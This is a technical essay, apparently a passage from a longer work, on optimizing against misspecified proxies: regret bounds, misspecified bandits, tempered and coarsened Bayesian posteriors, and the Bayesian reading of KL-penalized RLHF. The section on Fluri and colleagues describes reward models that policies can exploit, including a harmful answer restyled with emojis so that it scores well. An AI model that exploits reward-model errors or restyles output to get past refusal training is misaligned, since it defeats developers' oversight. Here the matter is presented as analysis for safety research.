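*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a field experiment in Switzerland. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomized whether each of about 2,000 refugee cases received a canton recommendation from an algorithm or one drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation a case had received.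 The algorithm raised the share of months in work over the first three years by 2.2 percentage points from 22.3% (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33).

Comparing the trial's results with the model's own predictions is more informative here. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the trial measured 3.9, so there was no sign that the prediction was exaggerated. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the trial found no clear effect. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the labor market after the period covered by the original training data. They had not planned to compare the cohorts.

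An older Swiss backtest predicted an 11-point rise in third-year employment, and the closest figure from the trial is 4.6. The winner's curse may explain part of the shortfall, but the backtest also ignored nationality quotas and assigned everyone at once, which gave it more room to improve matches than the real system had. The trial shows that the matching helps, which no model-based evaluation could have established alone.

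### How small must a fixed error be?

A simple inequality links the errors to the loss. Let x̂ be the option with the highest score and x* the option that is truly best. Then U(x̂) ≥ U(x*), and substituting U = V + e gives

V(x*) − V(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*).

So the value lost by choosing x̂ is at most the difference between the errors at x̂ and at the best option, which is zero if the errors are equal everywhere. If no error exceeds ε in size, the loss is at most 2ε, however many options the chooser compares. The worst case occurs when the proxy underrates the best option by ε and overrates a rival by ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) use this 2ε bound as a starting point in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*.

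If a bound on the proxy's error holds for every option, no amount of searching can find an option whose error exceeds it. Such a bound is hard to obtain because tests usually measure the proxy's average error over the reference distribution. An average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p at an option with probability p. If the average is 0.01 and the option has a probability of one in ten thousand, the error there could be as large as 100.

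The same reasoning shows how small the average absolute error must be to guarantee a good choice. An option that is worse than the best by L can win only if the errors at the two options differ by at least L. Together, those errors add at least pL to the average, where p is the probability of the less likely option. With a million equally likely options and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the average would have to be below one ten-millionth.

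Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove results of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a *policy*, a rule for acting in each situation, to earn a high reward. The developer often has no formula for the true reward and trains a reward model on examples as a proxy. A policy's *regret* is the true reward it gives up, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call a training distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

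Any distribution that includes every combination of situation and action is safe if the reward model's error, ε, is small enough. But the proof requires an ε that shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest combination, and this requirement provably can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. Realistic problems have so many combinations that no developer could train a reward model to that accuracy.

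For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe whenever some high-regret policy uses only combinations whose total probability is below ε. A reward model can overrate only those combinations and still have a low average error. In some problems, no training distribution is safe. Suppose there are at least 1/ε high-regret policies and no two share a combination. The probabilities of all their combinations add up to at most 1, so at least one policy uses combinations whose total probability is ε or less.

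In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data is unlikely to cover them all, and the reward model may give a high score to a style missing from that data.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score before maximizing it. The penalty is a constant λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is normally the model before this stage of training. Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch can still occur if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives at least one bad answer a sufficiently low probability.

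A KL penalty doesn't prevent an optimizer from exploiting a fixed bias, because the penalty grows slowly as the favored answer gets rarer. Moving all of the policy's probability to an answer with probability p under the reference policy incurs a penalty of λ·ln(1/p), where λ is the penalty's weight. For λ = 1 and a p of one in a million, the penalty is about 14. If the reward model overrates that answer by 17 and scores all the others at zero, the best policy under the penalty gives it a probability of about 96%. The mistake adds only 0.000017 to the average error under the reference policy.

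The penalized version also has a positive result. The optimized policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the training distribution covers everything, the average error is small enough, and the reference policy was not already optimal under the penalized true reward. Again, the necessary accuracy may be unattainable.

All these negative results concern the worst case. They prove that a harmful reward model with a low average error exists, but not how often training would produce one. Fluri acknowledges this in the summary, calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses, and leaves open how far they explain the failures seen in practice. The results do show that a low test error cannot by itself guarantee a good optimized policy.

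### Learning values from few trials

Even a bound on every error gives less protection when the chooser must learn the model by trying options. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and sees only the reward of that arm. In a linear bandit, d numbers called features describe each arm, and the learner assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. The model is misspecified if no set of weights gives the right expected reward for every arm.

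Lattimore and colleagues assume that some set of weights predicts every arm's reward to within ε. A learner who knew those weights could choose an arm whose reward is within 2ε of the best. But a learner who must estimate them from a small number of trials can, in general, guarantee only an arm within about ε√d of the best, where d is the number of weights.

With enough features, a huge number of arms can have feature vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another. Suppose one arm has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. A linear model that used the winning arm's features as its weights would predict 1 for that arm and within ε of 0 for the rest, so it would be nearly right everywhere. But the learner doesn't know which arm wins, and each trial of a losing arm rules out only that arm. On average, the learner has to try about half of the arms to find the winner.

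A learner who accepts a larger loss needs far fewer trials. Lattimore and colleagues show that, with d features, trying about 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen arms is enough to find one whose loss is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)). With 100 features, that is about 630 trials and a loss of up to about 30ε, whether there are a thousand arms or a billion. With enough data, the typical error in predicting the reward of a randomly drawn arm stays proportional to ε, without the factor √d, so the number of features affects this error much less than the error at the worst arm.

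Their bound on the total regret has two parts. One grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which is the usual regret from having to learn. The other adds a loss of order ε√d in every round, up to a logarithmic factor, and this loss doesn't shrink over time because the misspecification stays the same.

A bandit algorithm can keep missing the best arm even if its model is wrong about only that arm. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, consider any algorithm that performs as well as possible when the linear model is correct. Such an algorithm must stop trying bad arms early, and if there are enough arms, it will try at least one of them only a few times. Suppose this arm is actually the best and the linear model is wrong about it alone. The algorithm will probably make almost the same choices as before, so it will keep missing the best arm and its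 total regret will grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The harm here comes from underrating a good option, and if nobody tries that option, nobody learns that it was better than predicted. On the peaked line, the search chose an option because the model overrated it, and anyone who recorded the outcome would notice the error.

### Large errors that do no harm

These bounds give the worst case for an error of a given size. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, show that much larger errors can be harmless. In their example, two arms have true rewards of 20 and 18, and a single feature equals 3 for the better arm and 1 for the other. The model therefore predicts rewards of 3θ and θ for some number θ. Even θ = 9.5, which minimizes the larger of the two errors, misses each reward by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the arms.

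The learner nevertheless always picks the better arm. If the rewards contain no noise, the least-squares estimate of θ is a weighted average of 20/3 and 18, with weights that depend on how often the learner has tried each arm. This estimate is always positive, so 3θ is always greater than θ. The general bound allows a loss of 17 here, but the actual loss is zero.

Whether this example is safe depends on the order of the true rewards. If the rewards were 18 and 20 instead, θ would still always be positive, and the learner would pick the worse arm in every round. The same problem occurs with the peaked line. No outcome there is negative, so almost any weighting of the past data gives a positive slope, and the learner picks t = 1.

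Banerjee and Gopalan generalize the example to any number of arms. They define a *robust region*, the set of true rewards for which the linear model ranks the best arm first no matter how often the learner has tried each arm. With d features, one can check whether a set of rewards is in this region by fitting the model exactly to every group of d arms with linearly independent features and seeing whether it always ranks the best arm first. If it does, and small changes in the rewards would not alter this, the total regret of two standard algorithms, ε-greedy and LinUCB, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. ε-greedy usually takes the arm with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one, while LinUCB favors arms whose value is still uncertain. The result holds for the unmodified algorithms, whatever the size of the misspecification.

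Another line of work limits where the errors may occur. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) introduces *gap-adjusted misspecification*, in which the error at an option is at most a fraction ρ of the gap between that option's value and the best option's, with ρ below 1. The model can be far off about terrible options, but it must be nearly right about good ones and exactly right about the best. Because the error at x* is zero, the inequality for the loss implies that the loss at x̂ is at most ρ times itself, so it must be zero.

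That argument applies to a chooser who already has such a model. A learner who must estimate the model needs a stricter limit on ρ. The paper proves that LinUCB keeps its usual square-root regret if ρ stays below a limit that shrinks slowly as the number of rounds grows. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) contrasts this condition with a uniform bound on the error, under which the known guarantees allow regret to grow linearly with the number of rounds.

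The peaked line fails the condition at the peak, where it predicts 0.855 and the true outcome is 1. The overestimate at t = 1 would be permissible for a ρ of 0.95, because the error there is 0.95 and the gap is 1. A proxy with the same error at t = 1 but the correct value at the peak would have ranked the peak above t = 1.

Both conditions depend on the true values, which the chooser does not know. An analyst cannot confirm or refute them from the model's average error, but can collect real outcomes for the options ranked near the top and for a few lower down that the model may have underrated.

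## What does tempering a Bayesian update protect against?

An analyst may know that a model is wrong and still have no better one. Tempering keeps the model but lets the data move the conclusions less. In Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a parameter θ is proportional to its prior probability π(θ) times the likelihood p(data | θ), which is the probability that the model with parameter θ gives to the data. The *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*:

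π_η(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · p(data | θ)^η.

If one parameter makes the data a million times as probable as another, ordinary Bayes multiplies the odds between them by a million, while η = 0.5 multiplies them by a thousand. (Soft optimization uses a similar formula to choose among options, with scores in place of log-likelihoods.)

### Counting n observations as ηn

Suppose a restaurant's reviews are normally distributed around an unknown mean θ with a known variance σ². A review y contributes the factor exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²) to the likelihood. Raising this to the power η gives exp(−η(y − θ)²/2σ²), which is what the factor would be if the noise variance were σ²/η. Tempering therefore divides the noise precision, 1/σ², by 1/η. If the prior for θ is normal with mean μ and variance τ², the posterior is normal with

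mean = μ + w(ȳ − μ), where w = ηn/(ηn + σ²/τ²),

variance = 1/(1/τ² + ηn/σ²).

Here ȳ is the average of the n reviews. The sample size appears only in the product ηn, so n reviews count as ηn reviews. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) uses a normal example of this kind to introduce its method for choosing η. The next table uses a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 9 and η = 1/3.

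| Reviews | Weight on the data, η = 1 | Weight, η = 1/3 | Posterior standard deviation, η = 1 | Standard deviation, η = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 900 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 90,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

With nine reviews, tempering pulls the estimate well back towards the prior. With 900, it barely moves the estimate but makes the posterior 1.7 times as wide. If the reviewers add half a star for a harbour view, the estimate ends up half a star too high with or without tempering.

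More generally, multiplying the log-likelihood by a constant doesn't move its peak, so under the usual conditions a fixed η changes the spread of the posterior but not the parameter it converges to. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the theory, that this is still the pseudo-true parameter. To target a different parameter, an analyst has to replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one less sensitive to outliers.

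### Correcting overconfidence

A wrong model can give the wrong spread even when it estimates the right quantity. In an example from *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026), an analyst estimates a mean and assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, the estimate is still unbiased, but a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. Setting η to 1/4 doubles the width of the interval and restores 95% coverage.

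A single η is often not enough when the model has several parameters, because the posterior may be too narrow for some of them and not others. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) illustrates this with simulated count data. One method in the paper applies a learning rate to a measure of fit other than the likelihood. In one setting with 500 observations and a target coverage of 95%, the calibrated rate gave 94.0% and 95.4% coverage for two parameters but only 88.8% for the interaction between them.

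Coverage in this literature usually means that the interval contains the pseudo-true parameter. The pseudo-true parameter equals the true mean in the example with the wrong standard deviation, but not in the example of the restaurant with the harbour view.

### A posterior that does not settle

Tempering has a stronger justification when ordinary Bayes fails to find even the best of the models under consideration. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) constructed a simple case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw x uniformly between −1 and 1 and let y be normal noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The average of y is zero at every x, so the best prediction is a flat line at zero.

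The analyst considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with substantial prior weight on the simple ones, and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. Only this last assumption is false. Although the points at (0,0) lie exactly on the correct line, ordinary Bayes with 100 data points produces a wavy curve that predicts badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0,0), ordinary Bayes did very well on the rest. Tempered Bayes also did well on the full data with a learning rate of about 0.4, which their algorithm, SafeBayes, chose from the data.

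Their main experiments replace the polynomials with up to 50 or 100 independent inputs, of which only four affect y. As the sample grew, ordinary Bayes favored models with more and more useless inputs. Over the first 100 points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 inputs than with 50. When the noise really was constant, the extra inputs did no harm. SafeBayes chose roughly the right number of inputs whether or not the noise was constant. It needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy when half the points were at zero, as expected, because those points carry little information.

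The failure persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points were scattered slightly around (0,0), and standard alternatives such as AIC, BIC and cross-validation between models also had serious problems. One common choice of prior prevented the failure, but it returned when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the share of easy points. They admit that they chose the example to be difficult and leave open how often real data behave like this.

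### Why averaging rewards bad curves

A Bayesian prediction averages over all the parameters in the posterior. Each polynomial model has the same noise at every x, but the spread of the averaged prediction can vary with x. If the posterior contains many complicated curves that pass close to (0,0) and disagree elsewhere, their average prediction is sharp at x = 0 and vaguer at other values. This resembles the real data better than any single model can.

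Ordinary Bayes scores predictions by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability density they assigned to the outcome. Half the data lie at (0,0), where the sharp average predicts well enough to more than make up for its poor predictions elsewhere. Its log loss can therefore be lower than the flat line's, even if every curve in the average is worse than the flat line. Updating then need not shift the posterior away from the bad curves.

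Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. After about 90 data points in one run, the ordinary Bayesian prediction was ahead of the best single model by more than 30 nats. If the model and prior were right, the probability of such a lead would be below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Hypercompression could not happen if the set of models already included every average of its members. Someone who cares only about log loss is better off leaving η at 1.

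### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

SafeBayes tries a list of learning rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256. For each one, it goes through the data in order:

1. It computes the tempered posterior from the points seen so far.
2. It calculates the log loss of each parameter on the next point and averages these losses over the posterior.
3. It adds the result to a running total.

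The learning rate with the lowest total wins.

The second step differs from ordinary Bayes, which averages the predictions first and then takes the log loss. Suppose two parameters are equally likely and give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.69. The separate log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. This difference is large because the parameters disagree, and it would be zero if they agreed. SafeBayes thus penalizes a posterior that predicts well only by mixing parameters that are individually bad. If the ordinary posterior has already concentrated on parameters that make similar predictions, the penalty is small and η can stay close to 1.

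Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing η by the log loss of the averaged predictions, which might seem more natural for a Bayesian. The chosen value was near 1, because the mixing that caused the problem also lowers this loss.

For a linear model with known noise variance, the tempered posterior mean equals a ridge regression estimate with a penalty proportional to 1/η. SafeBayes then works much like choosing that penalty by cross-validation on squared error.

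### What the best model is best at

SafeBayes is designed to find the pseudo-true parameter, whose model has the lowest expected log loss on new data from the same distribution. Grünwald proved earlier that it converges to this model if the prior gives enough weight to models near the best one and the probabilities that any two models assign to the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. The theorem applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, rather than to the final posterior. Normal regression models violate the second condition, so the support for SafeBayes in regression comes from the experiments.

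Low log loss is seldom what an analyst ultimately wants. It helps with other tasks only if a good fit in KL divergence implies good performance on them. For a linear model with normal noise,

expected log loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

At any given σ², the coefficients with the lowest log loss therefore also have the lowest squared error. The best σ² equals the best model's expected squared error, so it correctly measures how accurate that model's predictions are. Grünwald and van Ommen call minimizing squared error and estimating its size the *KL-associated tasks* of the linear model.

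Both properties are averages over the data distribution. In the polynomial example, the best model's noise variance is half that of the noisy points. This is correct on average, but it is too low where x is nonzero and too high where x is zero.

A smaller η does not help with tasks not tied to KL fit in this way. For those tasks, Grünwald and van Ommen say the analyst should design a new model or build a substitute likelihood from the loss that matters.

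### Allowing for slightly corrupted data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, arrive at tempering from a different starting point. They suppose that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. The analyst should therefore update on the ideal data being close to the observed data, rather than identical to them. The result is a *coarsened posterior*.

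They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is another name for KL divergence, between the observed and the ideal frequencies. Since the analyst won't know the exact distance, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The coarsened posterior is then approximately a tempered posterior with

η = 1/(1 + n/α).

This learning rate falls as data accumulate. The effective sample size ηn equals 1/(1/n + 1/α), which never exceeds α, so the posterior stays uncertain no matter how large the sample gets.

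Miller and Dunson illustrate this with trials that each succeed or fail. One hypothesis is that the success rate is exactly 50%, and the other is that it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The analyst gives the hypotheses equal prior probability and wants to tolerate corruption that shifts the observed rate by about two percentage points, which corresponds to α = 1,250. The table shows the posterior probability of the 50% hypothesis, calculated with their formulas.

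| Trials (n) | Effective sample size (ηn) | Ordinary posterior, 51% successes | Coarsened posterior, 51% successes | Coarsened posterior, 56% successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 556 | 95% | 94% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 92% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,235 | below 0.0001% | 96% | 0.4% |

Ordinary Bayesian updating eventually rejects a hypothesis that is off by one percentage point. The coarsened version keeps that hypothesis but still rejects one whose error is well beyond the tolerance.

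The same idea helps in estimating how many groups a dataset contains. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups with skewed distributions and fitted a model that assumes normal ones. As the sample grew, ordinary Bayes added more and more small groups to reproduce the skew, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. The coarsened posterior can be too vague, however, if the data contain less corruption than the analyst allowed for.

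The meaning of "slightly" depends on the measure, and relative entropy is an average over the data. Suppose the observed data are missing every case from a region that makes up one in ten thousand of the ideal data. The relative entropy is only about 0.0001, well below the average of 0.0008 that the analyst allows for in the example above, no matter how unusual or important those cases are. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) instead uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and fits the model by reweighting the data points. Removing that region would count as a small change by this measure too.

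### Tempering by goodness of fit

The coarsened posterior requires the analyst to guess the amount of corruption. Nachman and Thaler instead estimate it from how badly the model fits. They work with confidence intervals, but their method also gives the data less weight. They divide the log-likelihood ratio by a goodness-of-fit statistic γ, which is about 1 if the model is right and grows in proportion to the sample size if it is wrong. When the model is wrong, the effective sample size n/γ therefore levels off, and the interval stops shrinking at a width that reflects the misfit. Particle physicists already do something similar when they average measurements that disagree by more than their stated errors.

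The sandwich estimator, the standard correction for misspecification, adjusts the width of an interval but still lets the interval shrink to zero width around the pseudo-true value. A floor on the width helps only when the misfit shows up in the data. For example, ratings normally distributed around a value half a star too high fit a normal model perfectly, so γ stays near 1 and the interval narrows around the wrong value.

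### Predictions in large samples

A wider posterior for a parameter need not change predictions much. For the restaurant with 900 reviews, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is 0.10 with ordinary Bayes and 0.17 with η = 1/3. But a prediction of the next review also includes the noise, which has a standard deviation of 3, so the prediction's standard deviation is 3.002 with ordinary Bayes and 3.005 with η = 1/3.

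McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. As the sample grows, the predictions from any learning rate within a fixed positive range approach those of the single best-fitting parameter, and therefore one another. The proof mainly requires that the posterior concentrates, and it doesn't assume that the model is right. In simulations with a normal model, changing the learning rate η from 0.01 to 100 made almost no difference to predictions even in moderate samples, and a misspecified linear regression behaved the same way.

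Tempering therefore cannot repair predictions that are wrong because the best-fitting model is wrong. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) makes a similar point with a normal model whose standard deviation is fixed at 1. It calls tempered and related posteriors blind to misspecification, and proposes one that still gives reasonable predictions when the data have a different shape from the model.

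η can matter in small samples. If an event has not occurred in the few trials so far, the best-fitting parameter gives it a probability of zero, and any finite η with a sensible prior does better. McLatchie and colleagues found that η still affected predictions of a yes-or-no outcome in some simulated datasets with 100 observations.

Their result is compatible with the polynomial example, where ordinary Bayes did badly because the posterior had not concentrated. Although a sample of 100 is large for estimating one mean, it is small for choosing among models with up to 50 inputs. Ordinary Bayes recovered with more data, and the theorem implies that any advantage either method has over the other then fades.

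McLatchie and colleagues also note that their proof does not cover coarsened posteriors, because these never concentrate. Bayesian neural networks never meet the proof's assumptions, because different parameters can produce the same predictions. It is unclear which hierarchical models, meaning models with several layers of parameters, meet them.

### Choosing η from the data

Methods for choosing η have different aims. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared SafeBayes with three others. One matches the information that an ordinary update would be expected to gain if the model were right. Another matches the spread of estimates from a form of resampling. The third, by Syring and Martin, adjusts η until intervals computed from resampled data have the intended coverage, and it generally gave the best coverage. In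 some examples all four methods worked, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) adds another method but repeats the conclusion that none of the methods compared resolves severe misspecification in every case.

The choice of method can determine whether any tempering happens. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) applied five methods to simulated linear regressions with up to 5,000 observations. In the misspecified version, the model leaves out an important input.

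| Method | Model correct | Important input missing |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | η approaches a constant | η approaches a constant |
| Cross-validation on squared error | η approaches a constant | η approaches a constant |
| Bayesian cross-validation on log loss (exact or approximate) | η effectively infinite about half the time, otherwise falling towards zero | η falls roughly as 1/n |
| One split into training and test data | η effectively infinite about half the time, otherwise falling towards zero | The same |

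With an infinite η, the method ignores the prior and uses the best-fitting parameter. When η falls as 1/n, ηn stays roughly constant, so the posterior never concentrates. η probably falls this way because the missing input makes the data noisier than the model assumes, and this model can widen its predictions only by keeping the posterior wide. SafeBayes avoids this because its criterion doesn't reward mixing predictions across parameters.

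Ray and colleagues also prove limits on how fast η may fall as n grows. It must fall more slowly than 1/n for the usual normal approximation to the posterior to hold, and more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to be as good as the best-fitting parameter in large samples. The reason for the second limit can be seen in the ridge formula, where shrinkage adds a bias of about 1/(ηn). The random error of the estimate is about 1/√n, so the bias is negligible only if η is much larger than 1/√n.

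The methods tempered less on real data. Ray and colleagues tried three versions of a wage model, two of which omitted a relevant variable, on samples from a 1988 survey of the wages of 28,155 American men. SafeBayes nearly always chose a value close to 1, and exact Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite one.

Some checks cannot identify η even in principle. A rule proposed in 2024 simulates new data from the fitted model and picks the smallest η for which the real data do not look unusual. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) analyses this rule for linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the tempered posterior has the same centre and the check gives the same result for every η. If the variance is unknown and the analyst uses a standard uninformative prior, the result depends on η,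 the sample size and the number of inputs, but not on the data, so the choice of η is fixed before any data are collected.

The rule usually selects the smallest η on the list. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, this was 0.1, and the resulting 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new outcomes. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as the intervals from η = 1 or from a rate chosen on held-out data. The exact result does not extend to informative priors or other kinds of model, and Le does not dispute the promising results that the rule's inventors reported for a model of how word meanings change.

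Lee and colleagues use held-out data and give η its own prior. One of their two criteria favours posteriors that give high density to the pseudo-true parameter, and the other favours accurate predictions of single new observations. The two can lead to different learning rates. The insensitivity that McLatchie and colleagues proved is less of a problem here, because Lee and colleagues keep the training sample fixed and let the held-out sample grow. Some of their models also gain parameters as they gain data, so the posterior need not concentrate. Under both criteria, the held-out observations come from the same distribution as the training data, so the method tunes η to the reference distribution.

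## Does the case for tempering carry over to the option that wins the search?

A tempered posterior has the same mathematical form as a common rule for choosing cautiously among options, so an argument for one might seem to support the other. Written with an exponential, the tempered posterior is

π_η(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · exp(η · ln p(data | θ)).

The rule for choosing starts from the reference distribution q(x). The chooser wants a high average proxy score but pays a penalty for moving away from q, equal to the KL divergence divided by a positive number β. The distribution that strikes the best balance is

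p_β(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(β · U(x)).

At β = 0, this is an ordinary random draw from q. As β grows, it approaches the highest-scoring option that q can produce. Values in between give a form of soft optimization.

The proof is short. Let Z be the sum of q(x)·exp(β·U(x)) over all options. Expanding the logarithms shows that, for any distribution p,

β · (average of U under p) − KL(p‖q) = ln Z − KL(p‖p_β).

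The left side is β times the quantity the chooser wants to maximize. On the right, only the last divergence depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = p_β.

In RLHF, q is the language model before this stage of training and 1/β is the weight of the KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence, so that training approximates a posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) also describes the optimum as a generalized Bayesian update. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) applies this reading to sequences of actions, where a policy's shortfall is the penalty weight times its KL divergence from the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a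 strong penalty corresponds to a modest update.

Conversely, according to a result Jewson reviews, the ordinary posterior solves an optimization problem of this kind. It minimizes the average negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior.

| | Tempered posterior | KL-regularized choice |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns probabilities to | Parameters θ | Options x |
| Starting point | Prior | Reference distribution |
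| Score | Log-likelihood of the data | Proxy U |
| Exponent of zero | Prior unchanged | Random option from the reference distribution |
| Very large exponent | Best-fitting parameter | Highest-scoring option |

### How far the likeness goes

The case for tempering in a search is strongest when the scores contain more error than the chooser thinks. The chooser in the earlier example believed the scores had a reliability of 0.8 when it was really 0.5, and was still disappointed after shrinking them. Setting η = 1/4 lowers the weight on each score from 0.8 to 0.5, which removes the remaining overstatement whether the search covers three options or a thousand.

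This works even if some of the error is fixed, as long as it is unrelated to true quality. Suppose again that true quality makes up 0.5 of the variance of a single round of scores, fixed bias 0.3 and noise 0.2. Averaging many rounds removes the noise, so the correct weight on the average rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. With a fixed η, the weight would rise towards 1. The chooser therefore has to make η roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds, which caps the effective sample size much as Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior does.

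So tempering can correct the expected value of a winner under regressional Goodhart, but only if someone knows the right η, which repeated scoring can't reveal.

The same formula has also been used to make decisions. Grünwald and van Ommen connect it to Hedge, or exponential weights, a family of methods in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and favors those with low losses so far. These methods often have good worst-case guarantees without assuming that the data follow any fixed distribution, which seems useful when the model is wrong, although η may have to be as small as 1/√n. But they rely on the losses that the options actually caused, and a search that uses only U has no such feedback about V.

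The Bayesian reading of RLHF has the same gap. Unlike a likelihood, exp(βU) doesn't summarize observations of the world. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as an assumption that the model's output is optimal according to the reward, so the posterior describes outputs that are good by that reward, whatever their true value. They take the reward model as given and acknowledge as a limitation that it is always a proxy, which a language model can exploit.

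Their main argument for the KL penalty is about a different problem, which they call distribution collapse. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, and they consider this undesirable even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The Bayesian reading therefore explains the form of the penalty but gives no reason to expect the penalty to correct errors in the proxy.

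### What the argument for tempering assumes

Grünwald and van Ommen assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they judge predictions on further draws from it. They also need the task to be tied to the model's fit and the model to contain a parameter that is good enough for that task.

A single search doesn't change the distribution of the data. In the peaked-line example from Bastani and colleagues, past treatments were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they remain so after the analyst picks a treatment. The assumption of a fixed distribution fails only if the outcomes of chosen options are added to the data.

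The search changes where the model has to be accurate. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) distinguishes the source distribution, which produced the data, from the target distribution, on which the predictions must work. The relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both. The best line for a misspecified linear model depends on the target distribution, whereas a correct linear model has the same best line for both.

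With a peak at 0.9, the best line through the origin over the whole range has a slope of 0.95. For treatments above 0.99, the best slope is only about 0.05. Tempering gives less weight to the data that favour 0.95, but it supplies no evidence for 0.05. Refitting the line near the top of the range would give an accurate forecast there, so the analyst would no longer expect a large benefit. But the slope would still be positive, so t = 1 would still have the highest score.

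The model's fit doesn't determine the loss from a bad choice either, since the line can fit past outcomes almost perfectly and still recommend a worthless treatment. Grünwald and van Ommen outline a substitute for the likelihood for tasks like this. The analyst finds which action each parameter recommends, measures the loss from that action on the data, and uses the exponential of minus that loss, suitably scaled, as the new likelihood. Here, however, every line with a positive slope recommends t = 1 and every line with a negative slope recommends t = 0. Both treatments are worth nothing, so no reweighting of these lines can produce a good recommendation, and the analyst needs a different model.

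The remaining assumption is that the best available model is good enough. Grünwald and van Ommen have in mind models that are obviously wrong but adequate for a particular task, such as logistic regression in a spam filter, or a language model that assumes each word depends only on the previous three. In a search, the model must be adequate for the options it ranks highest, which is a different requirement from being adequate on average.

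Tempering can still help if the errors in the winning option's estimate come from a posterior that has not yet converged. In the polynomial example, someone who searched the wavy curve for its highest point would expect a gain that did not exist. The tempered curve was close to flat, so the expected gain would have been much smaller. But this error fades as data accumulate, so reducing it is little evidence that tempering also reduces errors that remain with unlimited data.

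### Softening the belief and softening the choice

The peaked line shows what each remedy does to an error that never fades. Suppose the analyst has 100 past treatments spread evenly over the range and gives the slope a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's noise variance is 0.0325, the line's mean squared error. The tempered posterior mean of the slope is then

0.95 · 100η / (100η + 0.0975).

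| Learning rate η | Slope, and predicted outcome at t = 1 | Chosen treatment | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |

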